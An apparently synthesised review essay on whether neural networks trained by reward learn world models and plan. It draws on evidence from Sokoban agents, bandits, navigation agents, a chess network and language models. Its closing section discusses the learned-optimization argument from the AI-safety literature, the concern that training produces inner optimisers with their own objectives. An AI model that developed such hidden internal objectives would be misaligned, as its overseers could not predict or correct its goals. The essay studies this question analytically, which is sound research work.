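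The network seems to keep whichever route connects first, or the one with more activity if they connect at the same time. Since all routes normally start growing at the same time, the shorter one usually connects first, and the network behaves as if it preferred short routes. The experiment shows that the strength of a route is not an estimate of its reward, but it used an artificial starting state, so it is not evidence that the network often chooses badly. The researchers suspect that the network's critic counts the active squares in the path channels, but they did not establish this.

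The ICLR 2026 abstract by Taufeeque and colleagues makes a narrower claim, describing the kernels as "part of a learned transition model" without mentioning a value function. The earlier claim remains in the paper's discussion, and the slides for the conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, list "sort of a value function" among the findings. The abstract fits the evidence best. The network can reject blocked routes and settle conflicts, but nobody has shown that it compares routes by how much reward they would bring.

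### Comparison with bidirectional search

In textbook bidirectional search, the searches from the start and the goal each keep a frontier, which is a list of states reached but not yet explored. The program repeatedly takes a state from one frontier, adds the states that a legal move connects to it, and stops when the two searches reach the same state. Searching from both ends can greatly reduce the number of states examined. If every state has three successors and the goal is ten moves away, a one-way search may have to examine 3^10 = 59,049 states at the final depth, while two five-move searches reach 2 × 3^5 = 486 at their final depths.

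The Sokoban network also works from both ends, extends its routes by legal moves and joins them where they meet. It can abandon a failed branch and take another. The first difference is that it never lists full states, which specify where the agent and all the boxes are. On an empty 8×8 board, four boxes can be arranged in 635,376 ways, even before counting the agent's position. One set of directions for the boxes needs only 64 × 4 = 256 values, but these do not record which box will make a given move.

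This format lets the network plan for several boxes at once, but it makes their interactions harder to represent. Whether a push is safe can depend on where another box will be by then. A textbook search would check this in every state. The network's short-term and long-term channels separate some early moves from later ones, but they do not store a full sequence of positions.

The network also has no frontier and no step that selects the next state to explore. Every square updates in every round using the same kernels, so all the routes grow together, and one route can influence another before either is complete, as on C3 in the small level. With enough time and memory, a bidirectional breadth-first search is guaranteed to find a shortest solution if there is one. The network can miss a solution because its activity fades, or produce a longer route because that route connected first.

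Despite these differences, the process is more than a reflex. The agent's first move can depend on a wall or target many squares away, through a chain of intermediate steps that the network constructs and revises before the agent moves. Each kernel applies a simple local rule, so "multi-step heuristics" is a fair description of them individually, but over many rounds the rules together perform a search.

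### Fixed rules and the four checks

The kernels encode transition information, which meets the first of the four checks, though researchers have found only part of the model. For the second check, the network combines this information with the current targets and walls to accept or reject routes, so it evaluates futures in a limited way, more by whether a route works than by how much reward it would bring. The third check has the strongest support, because editing either the box directions or the next-action channels changes what the agent does.

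Unlike the weights of a network trained on a single maze, the Sokoban network's kernels store a rule that applies on any square, and the network gets the positions of walls and targets from each observation. This explains how it could plan on new boards and around the walls that Bush and colleagues added during play.

If the rules of movement changed instead, so that a pushed box slid until it hit something, the kernels would still extend routes one square at a time. They would place turns on squares where a sliding box could not stop. Nothing in the known circuit would let the network learn the new rule from experience while its weights stay fixed. Failing this test would show that the network can't revise its transition model, but it wouldn't rule out planning, since a chess program with built-in rules has the same limitation. Nobody has reported such an experiment.

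## Training conditions that favour or prevent model-based computation

The Sokoban network learned rules for extending routes across a board, whereas the networks trained on the two-step task seem to have learned only a rule that links the better state to an action. Both kinds learned from reward with a model-free training rule, so the difference must come from their tasks, inputs or architectures. Researchers have varied many such conditions, sometimes one at a time, but most of these experiments measured only behaviour. They are therefore better evidence of when a network adapts than of how it chooses its actions.

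### Reward as an input

The training rule uses the reward to change the weights, but the hidden state receives no information about the reward unless the designers also supply it as an input. In *A neural network model for the orbitofrontal cortex and task space acquisition*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) tested how much this input matters, using a reservoir network, an RNN whose random internal connections never change. The network had 500 units, and training adjusted only their connections to the two outputs.

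In the first task, one of two options gave a reward, and the rewarded option changed every 100 trials. When the network received reward as an input, it made fewer and fewer errors before adapting to each new reversal. Without that input, it adapted less well.

The difference came from units that responded to a combination of choice and outcome. Some were most active when the network had chosen A and received a reward. While A was the good option, training strengthened their connections to the output for A. After a reversal, A no longer brought a reward, so these units were mostly silent and training changed their connections little. Training led a different set of units, active after an unrewarded choice of A, to promote the choice of B. Each block of trials therefore added to what the network had already learned. Units that responded to A whatever the outcome were active in both kinds of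 block, so training strengthened their connections to the output for A in one kind and weakened them in the other.

When Zhang and colleagues silenced 50 of the combined units in a trained network at the moment of decision, the network failed to reach the performance criterion in more than half of the blocks in which A was the good option. Silencing 50 units that responded to A alone impaired performance much less, which confirmed that the combined units were important. When the researchers stopped training after the 50th reversal, the intact network still adapted to new reversals within a few trials.

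The same design produced the model-based pattern of stay probabilities on the two-step task, and this again depended on the reward input. But only the last trial influenced the network's choices, and Zhang and colleagues classify it as a reward-as-cue agent, which is model-free. Their design gave the network little opportunity or incentive to learn another strategy. The reservoir's activity started afresh on every trial, so it could not accumulate evidence from earlier trials. With payout probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the last outcome indicates the better action 80% of the time. Ignoring reversals, an agent that follows it would earn a reward on 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 61% of trials, while an agent that always knew the good state would earn one on 68%.

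A network with fixed weights needs some signal of reward in its input to adapt to changing rewards, as Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues found in 2016, but that signal doesn't cause the network to plan.

### Variation, and enough time to use it

Even with the right inputs, training favours learning within an episode only if it earns more reward than a fixed habit. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) calculated when it does so in a two-armed bandit task. One arm always gives a reward of 0. The other arm's mean reward μ is fixed within an episode but drawn anew for each one from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σ_p. Individual rewards from that arm vary around μ with standard deviation σ_l. The agent has T pulls per episode.

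Suppose the agent pulls the uncertain arm n times and then sticks with whichever arm looks better. Its expected total reward is

−n + E[(T − n) · μ · P(μ̂ > 0)]

where μ̂ is its estimate of μ after the n pulls. The first term is the cost of exploring, since an exploratory pull loses 1 on average. The second is the expected benefit over the remaining T − n pulls, which the agent spends on the uncertain arm only if μ̂ is positive. An agent that never explores earns 0. The formula gives these results:

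| Variation between episodes (σ_p) | Noise in each payout (σ_l) | Pulls per episode (T) | Best number of exploratory pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 100 | 0 |

In the last row, the uncertain arm is almost never the better one, so the agent has little to learn by trying it. In the two rows above, the uncertain arm is better in 16% of episodes, but ignoring it is still the best policy because the agent would need too many pulls to recognise those episodes.

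Lange and Sprekeler trained LSTM networks on a grid of such conditions and found the same two regimes. Some networks explored and then chose, while others always took the safe arm. The boundary between the regimes moved with episode length, as the formula predicts. They also trained 1,000 networks, differing only in their random initialisation, close to the boundary on the side where learning earns slightly more reward. Some learned to explore and others never tried the uncertain arm. Both strategies are local optima there, meaning that small changes to the weights do not improve either. Favourable conditions can therefore produce different algorithms in different training runs, so an analysis of one network may not apply to others trained under the same conditions.

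In a second experiment, the agents' behaviour was closer to planning. An agent moved around a 6×6 grid with three hidden rewards. The smallest was always in the same place, the medium one was in one of five places, and the largest was in one of 11. Reaching a reward sent the agent back to its starting corner, so it could return as often as time allowed. Agents trained on short episodes always went straight to the small reward. Agents trained on longer episodes searched first for the medium reward and then for the large one. Once they had found the large reward, they took a shorter route back to it, and they switched to the small reward when too little time remained to reach the large one again.

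Lange and Sprekeler describe this as showing "clear hallmarks of model-based behavior". They add that the agents were undecided where two moves led to equally short routes, and they say this shows that the agents had learned the relevant transitions. This evidence is weak, because an agent following habits learned from reward would also be undecided between two equally good moves, especially since the training rule gave a bonus for varied behaviour. The effects of the moves never changed, and a reward could be in only 17 places, so a network could have learned a route to each. The experiment does show that episode length alone can determine whether a network searches at all.

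The agents also did worse when test episodes were longer or shorter than those used in training. A network may therefore appear unable to learn only because its training episodes were too short for learning to be worthwhile.

### More diverse tasks

More varied training makes a memorised answer less useful, but the effect depends on what varies. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) separated three kinds of variation in a grid world called Banyan. The agent has to make a goal object by combining or transforming other objects, sometimes over several stages. The agent is told which object to make but not the recipe. The map layout, the objects and the structure of the recipe can vary independently.

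Seth and colleagues first trained agents on one set of tasks and then switched to a new set. Success fell less at the switch when the first set had more variation of any kind. After training on the second set, agents trained with more variation in recipe structure also did better on the first set, but variation in layouts and objects did not have this effect. Seth and colleagues suggest that an agent can reuse one order of steps across many layouts and objects, whereas each recipe structure requires its own order.

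Over a longer series of task sets, agents improved less on new sets when each set was more diverse. The agents trained on ten sets in succession, with their weights changing throughout. When each set combined 16 layouts with 16 recipe structures, the success rate rose from about 69% at the end of the first set to about 94% at the end of the tenth. With 256 of each, it rose only from 79% at the end of the third set to 81% at the end of the tenth. These agents still improved on the first set, from 77% to 93%, although they no longer trained on it. They seem to have kept learning what all the sets had in common but failed to learn what was specific to each new one. Larger networks, a transformer in place of the RNN and three continual-learning methods all failed to remove the plateau.

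These controlled comparisons measured only performance. Seth and colleagues did not test whether the agents had an internal model or a plan. The rules for combining objects also stayed the same in every task, much like the fixed transitions in the two-step task, so an agent could store them in its weights and never had to revise them during an episode. The training comparison by Jensen, Doohan and colleagues is more specific because it linked rewards that vary independently across places and times to a readable plan of future locations.

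### Goals with several steps

For a broad range of goals, there is a mathematical result. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals has a policy from which an observer can recover the environment's transition probabilities. The theorem holds whatever the architecture or training method. It assumes that:

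- the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change
- the agent can get from any state to any other, and always observes the current state
- the agent receives a goal as input and chooses its actions deterministically
- for every goal of up to n steps, it succeeds with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability.

A goal here is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. A sequence's depth is the number of subgoals in it. The proof requires the agent to be competent on only a small subset of these goals.

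The agent's choices between sequences reveal its model. Suppose an observer wants to know how often action a in state s leads to state s′, and the true probability is 0.8. In a simplified version of the method, the agent must take the action ten times and can succeed either by reaching s′ at most k times or by reaching it more than k times. Its first move commits it to one of the two. The probability of at most seven successes in ten is 0.32, and that of at most eight is 0.62, so an optimal agent chooses "more than k" when k is 7 and "at most k" when k is 8. An observer who sees it switch there can infer that the transition probability is between about 0.74 and 0.84, without looking inside the agent. With 100 attempts, the range would be about 0.01 wide.

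An imperfect agent blurs the switch. With δ = 0.5, it could still bet on "more than 8", because that has a probability of 0.38, which is over half of 0.62. In general, the error in the recovered probability P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the permitted error is 0.19 at depth 11, 0.06 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. This limit can be too loose for rare transitions. For P = 0.01 at depth 101, the permitted error is 0.015, which is more than the probability itself, so the agent could be wrong about whether the transition ever happens.

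Richens and colleagues also prove that their result depends on goals that take more than one action. An agent can be optimal for every goal that it must reach with its very next action while its policy places no useful limit on any transition probability. The policy shows which action is more likely to succeed, but both actions might succeed often or both rarely.

The theorem does not imply that the agent plans. A lookup table that stored the correct first move for every goal and history would place the same bets, and the observer would recover the same model from it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof establishes that the policy encodes a model, but leaves open whether the agent uses one to plan. They still conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This is right about the information an agent needs, but it does not settle whether the agent predicts outcomes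 before it acts. In practice, there are so many possible goals that a complete table is implausible, which is a reason to look for a more compact mechanism but does not show that one exists.

Two of the theorem's assumptions matter particularly for RNNs. It assumes a fully observed environment, while meta-RL networks usually have to infer something hidden. It also assumes that transitions never change, so it does not address whether an agent could revise its model, as the fourth check requires.

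The agent also doesn't have to meet the conditions perfectly. In an environment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee no longer applied. A simplified version of their method still recovered the transitions with low average error, and the error shrank as the agents became competent at deeper goals. A follow-up, *World Models in Pieces* (2026), requires competence at goals that isolate a single transition instead of at all goals. On this account, an agent may have an accurate model of some transitions and a poor one of others.

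### Missing observations

An agent that always sees the current state can often react to it without predicting anything. Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, withheld most observations from their agent. At each step, the agent received the real observation with probability p. Otherwise it received the output of an internal model, a second network that took the previous observation and action as input. The agent could not tell real observations from generated ones. Training adjusted both networks to earn more reward and never compared the model's output with the missing observation.

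The task was to swing a hanging pole upright by moving the cart it was attached to, and then to balance it. With p = 10%, the agent received an average of nine generated observations between two real ones, and still solved the task. With p = 5%, it solved the task about half the time.

Freeman and colleagues tested what the model had learned by training new controllers entirely inside it and then running them on the real cart. Models that had developed with few real observations were more likely to produce controllers that could swing the pole up and balance it briefly. When real observations were plentiful, the agent did not need the model, and training did not produce a useful one. This is good evidence that withholding observations can lead reward training to produce a predictor.

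The predictor was not accurate, though. In one learned model, the pole balanced at a slant. Freeman and colleagues explain that the agent needed predictions mainly for the swing. Keeping the pole upright is easy enough that an occasional real observation suffices, so training for reward did little to make that part of the model accurate. They also give an example in which the model can be almost arbitrarily wrong. For a pole that starts nearly upright, one can choose equations of motion at random and design a controller that balances the pole under those equations. For a wide range of choices, the same controller also balances the real pole.

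Success with missing observations therefore does not prove that an agent's model is correct. It does not show planning either, because the controller reacted to the current observation, real or generated, and did not compare possible futures. The designers had supplied a separate network whose output had the form of an observation. Freeman and colleagues note that a sufficiently powerful controller could treat that output as an arbitrary code, like the hidden state of an ordinary RNN, and they report a grid-world example of this.

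### Pressure towards simple policies

Simplicity is a less straightforward condition, since it can favour either a general rule or a habit. The two-pathway network in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* contains both a penalised and a less restricted RNN. Both receive the same input. The default network has a policy π₀, and the control network has a policy π that determines the agent's actions. Training maximises

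E[R] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π|π₀)]

where R is the total reward and λ sets the strength of the two penalties. L(π₀) measures the complexity of the default network, and training limits it by adding noise to that network's activity. L(π|π₀) measures how far the control policy departs from the default:

L(π|π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)), summed over actions a

Suppose the default policy gives action 1 a probability of 0.9. A control policy with the same probabilities incurs no penalty, but one that gives action 2 a probability of 0.9 incurs a penalty of 0.9 log 9 − 0.1 log 9 = 1.76. Overriding the default is therefore worthwhile only if it increases reward by more than 1.76λ.

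The default network therefore tends to learn whatever is right most of the time, and the control network handles the exceptions. In one navigation task, a cue indicated which of two goals was current, and one goal came up more often than the other. The default network learned to ignore the cue, so when the control network was removed, the agent always went to the more frequent goal. The penalty had removed the information about the current goal, which a model-based agent would need most.

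*Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* reports that, on the two-step task with announced reversals, the control network's choices had the model-based pattern and the default network's choices had the model-free one. Removing the control network made the agent's choices less model-based. But the paper acknowledges that this clean division appeared only with "carefully-chosen parameterizations". Across much of the range of settings, both networks had mixed patterns, and either one could be mainly model-based or mainly model-free.

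Simplicity pressure can therefore produce the clean division, but it usually does not. The division is also only between patterns of choice, and the control network could have produced its pattern with a lookup table.

### Reward or correct answers as the training signal

In reward-based training, a network receives a score for its response, whereas in supervised training it is given the correct response. Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, trained the same RNN architecture both ways. In their main task, the network received two noisy signals and a cue that indicated which one mattered. After a delay, it had to report the direction of that signal.

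Supervised training and reward training could both produce accurate networks, but the internal dynamics differed. When a stimulus stayed on for a long time, the activity of supervised networks nearly always settled into a steady pattern. In reward-trained networks, it often settled into a lasting oscillation, especially when the stimulus was ambiguous. A wider range of initial weights made these oscillations much more common with reward training but had hardly any effect with supervised training. The reward-trained networks also had groups of similar size for the two directions, while the supervised networks' groups were usually unequal.

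This direct comparison on identical tasks shows that the training signal can affect how a network computes, but it cannot show whether reward favours planning. The response ends the trial, so the network never has to predict which state an action leads to or choose a sequence of actions. It only has to add up evidence, remember the result and respond. A steady pattern or an oscillation could do that, and neither is closer to a transition model.

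*Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks*, a review by Sandbrink and Summerfield (2024), includes an experiment on something closer to a transition model. On each trial, an LSTM could either observe the outcome of a gamble without earning anything or place a bet without seeing the result. In some blocks, the environment often changed the chosen bet at random. The agent's efficacy, e, is the probability that its choice takes effect. Suppose two options pay with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a changed bet is equally likely to fall on either. An agent that knows the better option then wins each bet with probability 0.5 + 0.3e, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so observing is useless when e is 0.

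Networks trained only on reward failed to adjust their behaviour to their efficacy, a single number that describes how reliable their actions are. Networks that were also trained to predict their efficacy through an extra output succeeded, and their activity represented it clearly. This suggests that a predictive training signal can help where reward alone does not. However, the actor also received the prediction as an input, so the successful networks differed in architecture as well as training signal. Efficacy also contains far less information than a model of where each action leads.

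The maze networks learned by imitation and the Sokoban networks by reward, but they also differed in task and architecture, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the training signal on planning.

### A hidden structure that agents failed to learn

*Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) introduced a task that seems to have many of the right conditions, but agents trained on it did not learn the adaptation it was designed to reward. The task is a video game in which an agent dips stones into potions to change their size, colour or shape, and drops them into a cauldron for points. A stone is worth −3, −1, 1 or 15 points depending on its appearance. These values and the potions' effects stay the same for an episode of ten trials and then change. There are 167,424 possible combinations, called chemistries, so memorising them is impractical.

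Some rules hold in every chemistry. For example, red and green potions always have opposite effects. If a red potion makes a stone large in the current episode, the agent can infer, without testing it, that a green one will make a large stone small. An agent that has learned these rules can work out a new chemistry from a few experiments and then plan which potions to use.

The researchers compared two trained agents with three programs. The oracle is given the chemistry at the start. The ideal observer infers it by Bayes' rule and searches through the possible actions. The random heuristic picks a stone, applies potions at random until the stone is worth 15 points, then starts on the next one.

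| Agent | Average score per episode |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 288.5 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| VMPO (trained) | 156.2 |
| VMPO (trained), symbolic version | 155.4 |
| Random heuristic | 145.7 |
| IMPALA (trained) | 140.2 |

The better trained agent closed only about 8% of the gap between the random heuristic and the ideal observer. Further analysis suggested that it, too, ignored the chemistry's structure. The score was the same in the symbolic version, which did not require the agent to recognise objects or move a hand, so perception and movement were not the obstacle. Wang and colleagues also experimentally ruled out multi-step decisions as the sole cause of the low score, and concluded that the agent had failed to identify the hidden structure.

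The ideal observer started each episode without knowing the chemistry and still earned 99% of the oracle's score, so there was ample time to learn the chemistry and a large reward for doing so. This rules out the explanation suggested by Lange and Sprekeler's result, that ignoring the structure was sensible because it took too long to learn. Training probably got stuck at a strategy that was good enough to be hard to leave, as happened to some of the bandit networks near the boundary.

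The result is limited evidence about RNNs, because the VMPO agent's memory was a transformer, a network that draws on stored past inputs. It also should not be taken as a permanent limit of reward training, since Seth and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which agents trained on a very broad range of tasks adapted to new ones with their weights fixed. *Alchemy* does show that a varied task, a reward signal and enough time do not always produce the intended computation.

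### What kind of evidence supports each condition

In the table, "controlled comparison" means that researchers changed the condition and compared the results. "Co-occurrence" means only that the condition was present in networks that had the behaviour or mechanism.

| Condition | Kind of evidence | What it supports | Counterexample or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward as an input | Controlled comparison | Adaptation to changed rewards with fixed weights | The reservoir network used only the last trial's outcome as a cue |
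| Variation between episodes, and time to learn | Controlled comparison, with a calculation for bandits | Learning within an episode instead of a fixed habit | Near the boundary, some networks never explore; Alchemy agents failed despite ample time |
| More diverse tasks | Controlled comparison | Better transfer to new tasks | Later learning stalls; no test for a plan |
| Independent rewards for each place and time | Controlled comparison, but the tasks differ in several ways | A readable plan of future places | Training by imitation, with rewards given in advance |
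| Competence at many multi-step goals | Theorem | A transition model that an observer can recover from the policy | The agent need not use the model to plan |
| Missing observations | Controlled comparison | A predictor trained only by reward | The predictor can be wrong, and the controller only reacts |
| A penalty on complexity | Co-occurrence at selected settings | Separate model-based and model-free patterns of choice | Mixed patterns at many other settings |
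| Reward instead of correct answers | Controlled comparison | Different internal dynamics | The tasks do not require planning |
| Extra training to predict efficacy | Controlled comparison, but the architecture also changed | Adjustment to how reliable actions are | Efficacy is only one number |
| Several internal rounds per move | Co-occurrence with a plan | Time to extend and correct routes | A Sokoban network with one round per move also forms a plan |
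| Memory laid out like the board | Controlled comparison for scores, co-occurrence for planning | Better performance on new Sokoban levels | The maze networks formed plans without such a layout |

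## What the findings imply for other learned agents

The best evidence of planning so far comes from small grids whose full layout the network received as input. Agents in richer environments have to remember what is out of sight, and it is less obvious what a plan would look like in their activity.

### Foraging, and navigating blind

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained agents to survive in arenas of 96×96 squares. Each arena is new, and the agent can see only the 9×11 squares around it. Cows provide food but become scarce where the agent has eaten, and predators chase it on sight. The agent earns up to 0.5 points per step for keeping its health, food, water and energy above half. Its recurrent core is a GRU with 512 units, trained with a model-free rule for 3 billion steps.

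In a new arena, the trained agents first moved outwards in widening loops, then returned directly to food patches they had found. They preferred patches where they had eaten less, met fewer predators and seen more cows. Agents without recurrence did much worse, so memory mattered. But an agent can choose a patch by remembering past meals and dangers there, without predicting what will happen on the way.

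The main evidence for planning is that linear decoders could use the agent's hidden state to estimate its position 50 to 100 steps into the future better than a baseline that used average displacement. However, these agents were trained to output their current position relative to the start as well as to earn reward. Decoding fell to chance in agents trained without this extra signal, so reward alone did not produce the decodable representation.

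A record of the current position could also explain much of the result. An agent at the eastern edge of the arena can't go further east, and an agent that has just fallen asleep will stay where it is for a while. The average-displacement baseline doesn't account for this. A decoder given only the current position would have been a better comparison, much like the raw-board probes in Sokoban. Simmons-Edler and colleagues varied the architecture and the training signals but did not overwrite the hidden state to see whether the agent would go somewhere else, so the evidence supports no stronger description than their own term, "planning-like".

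*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) provides stronger evidence that reward alone can produce a world model. The paper describes LSTM agents trained to reach given coordinates in virtual copies of real houses. The agents sensed only their own movement, so they could detect a wall only by failing to move. In houses they had never visited, they reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes. Their paths were less impressive, with an efficiency of 62.9%, where 100% means always taking the shortest route.

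To find out what an agent's memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues copied its final memory into a second agent, which started the same journey from the beginning. They had trained the second agent to use such memories, but in other houses. The second agent's efficiency was 85.0%. Only part of its improvement over the first agent came from the memory. The better estimate of the memory's contribution is about 13 points, the difference between this score and that of second agents given a blank memory or one from an untrained network. The second agents left out detours and took shortcuts through places the first agent had not visited, and the memory was equally useful for the journey back. A separate decoder could also draw a rough floor plan from the memory. Its overlap with the true plan averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for the memory of an untrained network.

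A floor plan specifies which moves are possible, so these agents pass the first of the four checks. The transplant does not show that the first agent planned with its map, because the second agent was itself trained to use that map. Decoders could predict the first agent's position about ten steps ahead, but long-range predictions failed, mainly when the agent had to turn back. Wijmans and colleagues point out that an agent able to foresee a dead end would not have entered it. More generally, a decoder trained on where agents went cannot reveal a plan that the agent had to abandon.

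Giving agents a depth camera did not make the map easier to decode. Floor plans decoded from the trained network scored better on one measure, and those from the untrained network scored better on another. An agent that can see the walls has less need to remember them. Similarly, Freeman and colleagues found that their agent developed a useful predictor only when they made real observations scarce.

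A recurrent agent may also settle into a routine. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, let trained agents repeat the same maze or video-game level many times without resetting their memory. Once an agent had adapted, its hidden state traced nearly the same closed loop in every episode. This happened with three recurrent architectures and two very different training methods. Li and colleagues measured the stability of the loops by running two copies of the agent from slightly different states and following the gap δ between them:

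λ ≈ average of log(δ_{t+1}/δ_t)

If λ is −0.01, the gap shrinks by about 1% per step and falls to 37% of its original size after 100 steps. λ was mostly negative in trained agents and positive in untrained ones.

Both a habit and a planner that worked out the same route in each episode would produce such a loop, so the loops don't distinguish between the two. They matter more for interpreting interventions. The trained maze networks and the Sokoban network tended to return to the better plan after an experimenter stopped pushing them away from it. If small disturbances fade in most trained recurrent agents, this recovery alone is weak evidence that a network has evaluated its plans again. An edit at one place could also produce a complete alternative route, which is stronger evidence.

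### A fixed number of layers

An RNN can apply the same weights repeatedly for as long as time allows, and it can carry an unfinished plan over to the next move. A feedforward network with 15 layers makes 15 successive updates before it produces an output, and it keeps none of that computation for the next move. Its layers usually have separate weights, so it has to learn a rule again in every layer that uses it.

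Fixed depth limits how many steps can run in sequence but does not rule out planning. One layer can run many steps in parallel. In a transformer, attention heads can also pass information directly between any two positions, whereas most information in the Sokoban network spreads from neighbour to neighbour. Bush and colleagues' ResNet result suggested that layers can partly replace recurrent rounds.

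The best evidence comes from chess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. The network is a 15-layer transformer with one position for each square of the board. The researchers removed the handwritten search that the program normally combines with the network. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. In many of them, the player sacrifices a piece, the opponent captures it, and the player's next move wins.

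The experiment had three steps:

1. Change one detail of the position, such as a single piece, so that the network's preferred move changes but the weaker network's output hardly does.
2. Run the network on the changed position and record its activity.
3. Run it on the original position, but replace the activity at one square in one layer with the recorded activity.

In layer 10, the square where the player's second move would land mattered most. Replacing the activity there reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing the same at the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55. Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head in layer 12 that passes information from the second move's square to the first move's square. Removing that link reduced the log odds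 by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.

A network without recurrence can use a future move to choose the present one, at least in positions selected to require it. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the analysis and found that the network could process information up to seven moves ahead and consider alternative lines, though this varied greatly between positions.

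The result is weaker evidence about reward training, because Leela's move network learned by imitation. The program played against itself using tree search, and the network was trained to match its move probabilities to how often the search had explored each move. Like the maze networks of Jensen, Doohan and colleagues, it learned from a planner's output.

A follow-up shows that a network can look ahead without the result deciding its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) decoded the move the network would have chosen after each layer and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer preferred the winning move but the final output did not. The tests of Jenner and colleagues gave similar results on these puzzles, so look-ahead was still working. The later layers had shifted towards safer moves, usually replacing a check or a capture with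 a quiet move. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activity in layer 13 away from avoiding the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

The researchers ran the search that generates Leela's training targets on the same puzzles, and it put an average of 93.1% of the weight on the winning move, so the training objective was not at fault. The network had probably learned a preference for safety that is sensible in ordinary games and applied it where it was wrong. This complicates the third of the four checks, because a learned preference can override a plan even when the plan influences the output.

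### Future words in language models

The language models in these studies are transformers with a fixed number of layers. They generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Later positions can also draw on activity from earlier ones. A long answer therefore allows many more successive steps of computation than the model has layers.

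Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning in a language model. The model must internally represent a future word in a way that causes it to produce that word later, and the same representation must shape the words in between so that they lead up to it. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" because "accountant" is coming. They examined the mechanisms of Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and only the largest did this consistently. Suppressing its internal features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and boosting such features in the smaller models often corrected their errors.

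Rhyming couplets can test planning over more than two words, because the model could choose the last word of the second line before it begins the line. Hanna and Ameisen recount a 2025 study in which Lindsey and co-workers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku did this. A feature for "rabbit" influenced both the rhyme and the words that led up to it. The Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme in advance, but they seldom adapted the rest of the line to it.

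In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared three families of models on couplets. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme word from activity at the line break, about eight tokens before the word appeared. They replaced this activity with activity from a prompt that called for a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of completions switched to the new rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did, because these models still relied on the last word of the first line. The probe found information about the rhyme in all three models, but only Gemma-3-27B was using it at the line break.

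Even the Gemma result meets only half of what Hanna and Ameisen require. The experiment showed that the stored rhyme affects the last word, but did not test whether the rhyme also affects the words before it. The experiment also used only five pairs of prompts, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 78%.

Language models first learn to predict text, so these studies reveal more about what networks can do than about what reward training produces. The studies also don't set an upper limit on planning in language models, because the largest model tested had 70 billion parameters and larger models tended to show stronger signs of planning.

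### Does reward training favour planners?

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and co-workers, warned that training might produce a network that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches through possible actions or plans for one that scores well on an internal objective. A simplified version of the argument has three premises:

1. Varied tasks reward a network that adapts to each one.
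2. A planner is more compact than a list of memorised responses.
3. Training tends to find compact solutions.

*Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, develops the first premise by arguing that an inner learning algorithm needs only observations related to reward, observations related to past actions, a lasting memory and a distribution of tasks. It argues that most RL training meets these conditions. A single maze counts as a distribution of tasks if the agent starts from random places or sometimes acts at random.

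The experiments support the first premise when episodes are long enough and the right answer changes between them, though the failures on Alchemy show that even then it describes only a tendency. They do not support defining a task distribution so broadly. Wijmans and colleagues also trained blind agents in a single house with fixed coordinates. These agents learned the shortest paths and succeeded in every training episode, but they always failed in a new house, so varying their starting places had not taught them a method that worked elsewhere.

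Adaptation can also happen without planning. Conjecture bridges this gap with the theory of Ortega and colleagues, in which a trained agent approximates

P(a | history) = Σ P(a | ψ, history) P(ψ | history), summed over hidden tasks ψ

where P(a | ψ, history) is the probability that action a is best if the hidden task is ψ. The post suggests that an agent might consider a few likely values of ψ, predict the consequences of its actions under each, and choose the action that does best overall. That would be planning. In the two-step task, however, ψ has only two values, and the best action under each never changes. The sum then reduces to the probability that a given state is good, which latent-state inference tracks without predicting any consequences. Conjecture acknowledges that an agent might learn heuristics that approximate the whole sum at once, and describes its evidence for learned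 planning as weak. Part of that evidence was the behaviour of the DRC agent, and the later work on its internal mechanism has made that part considerably stronger.

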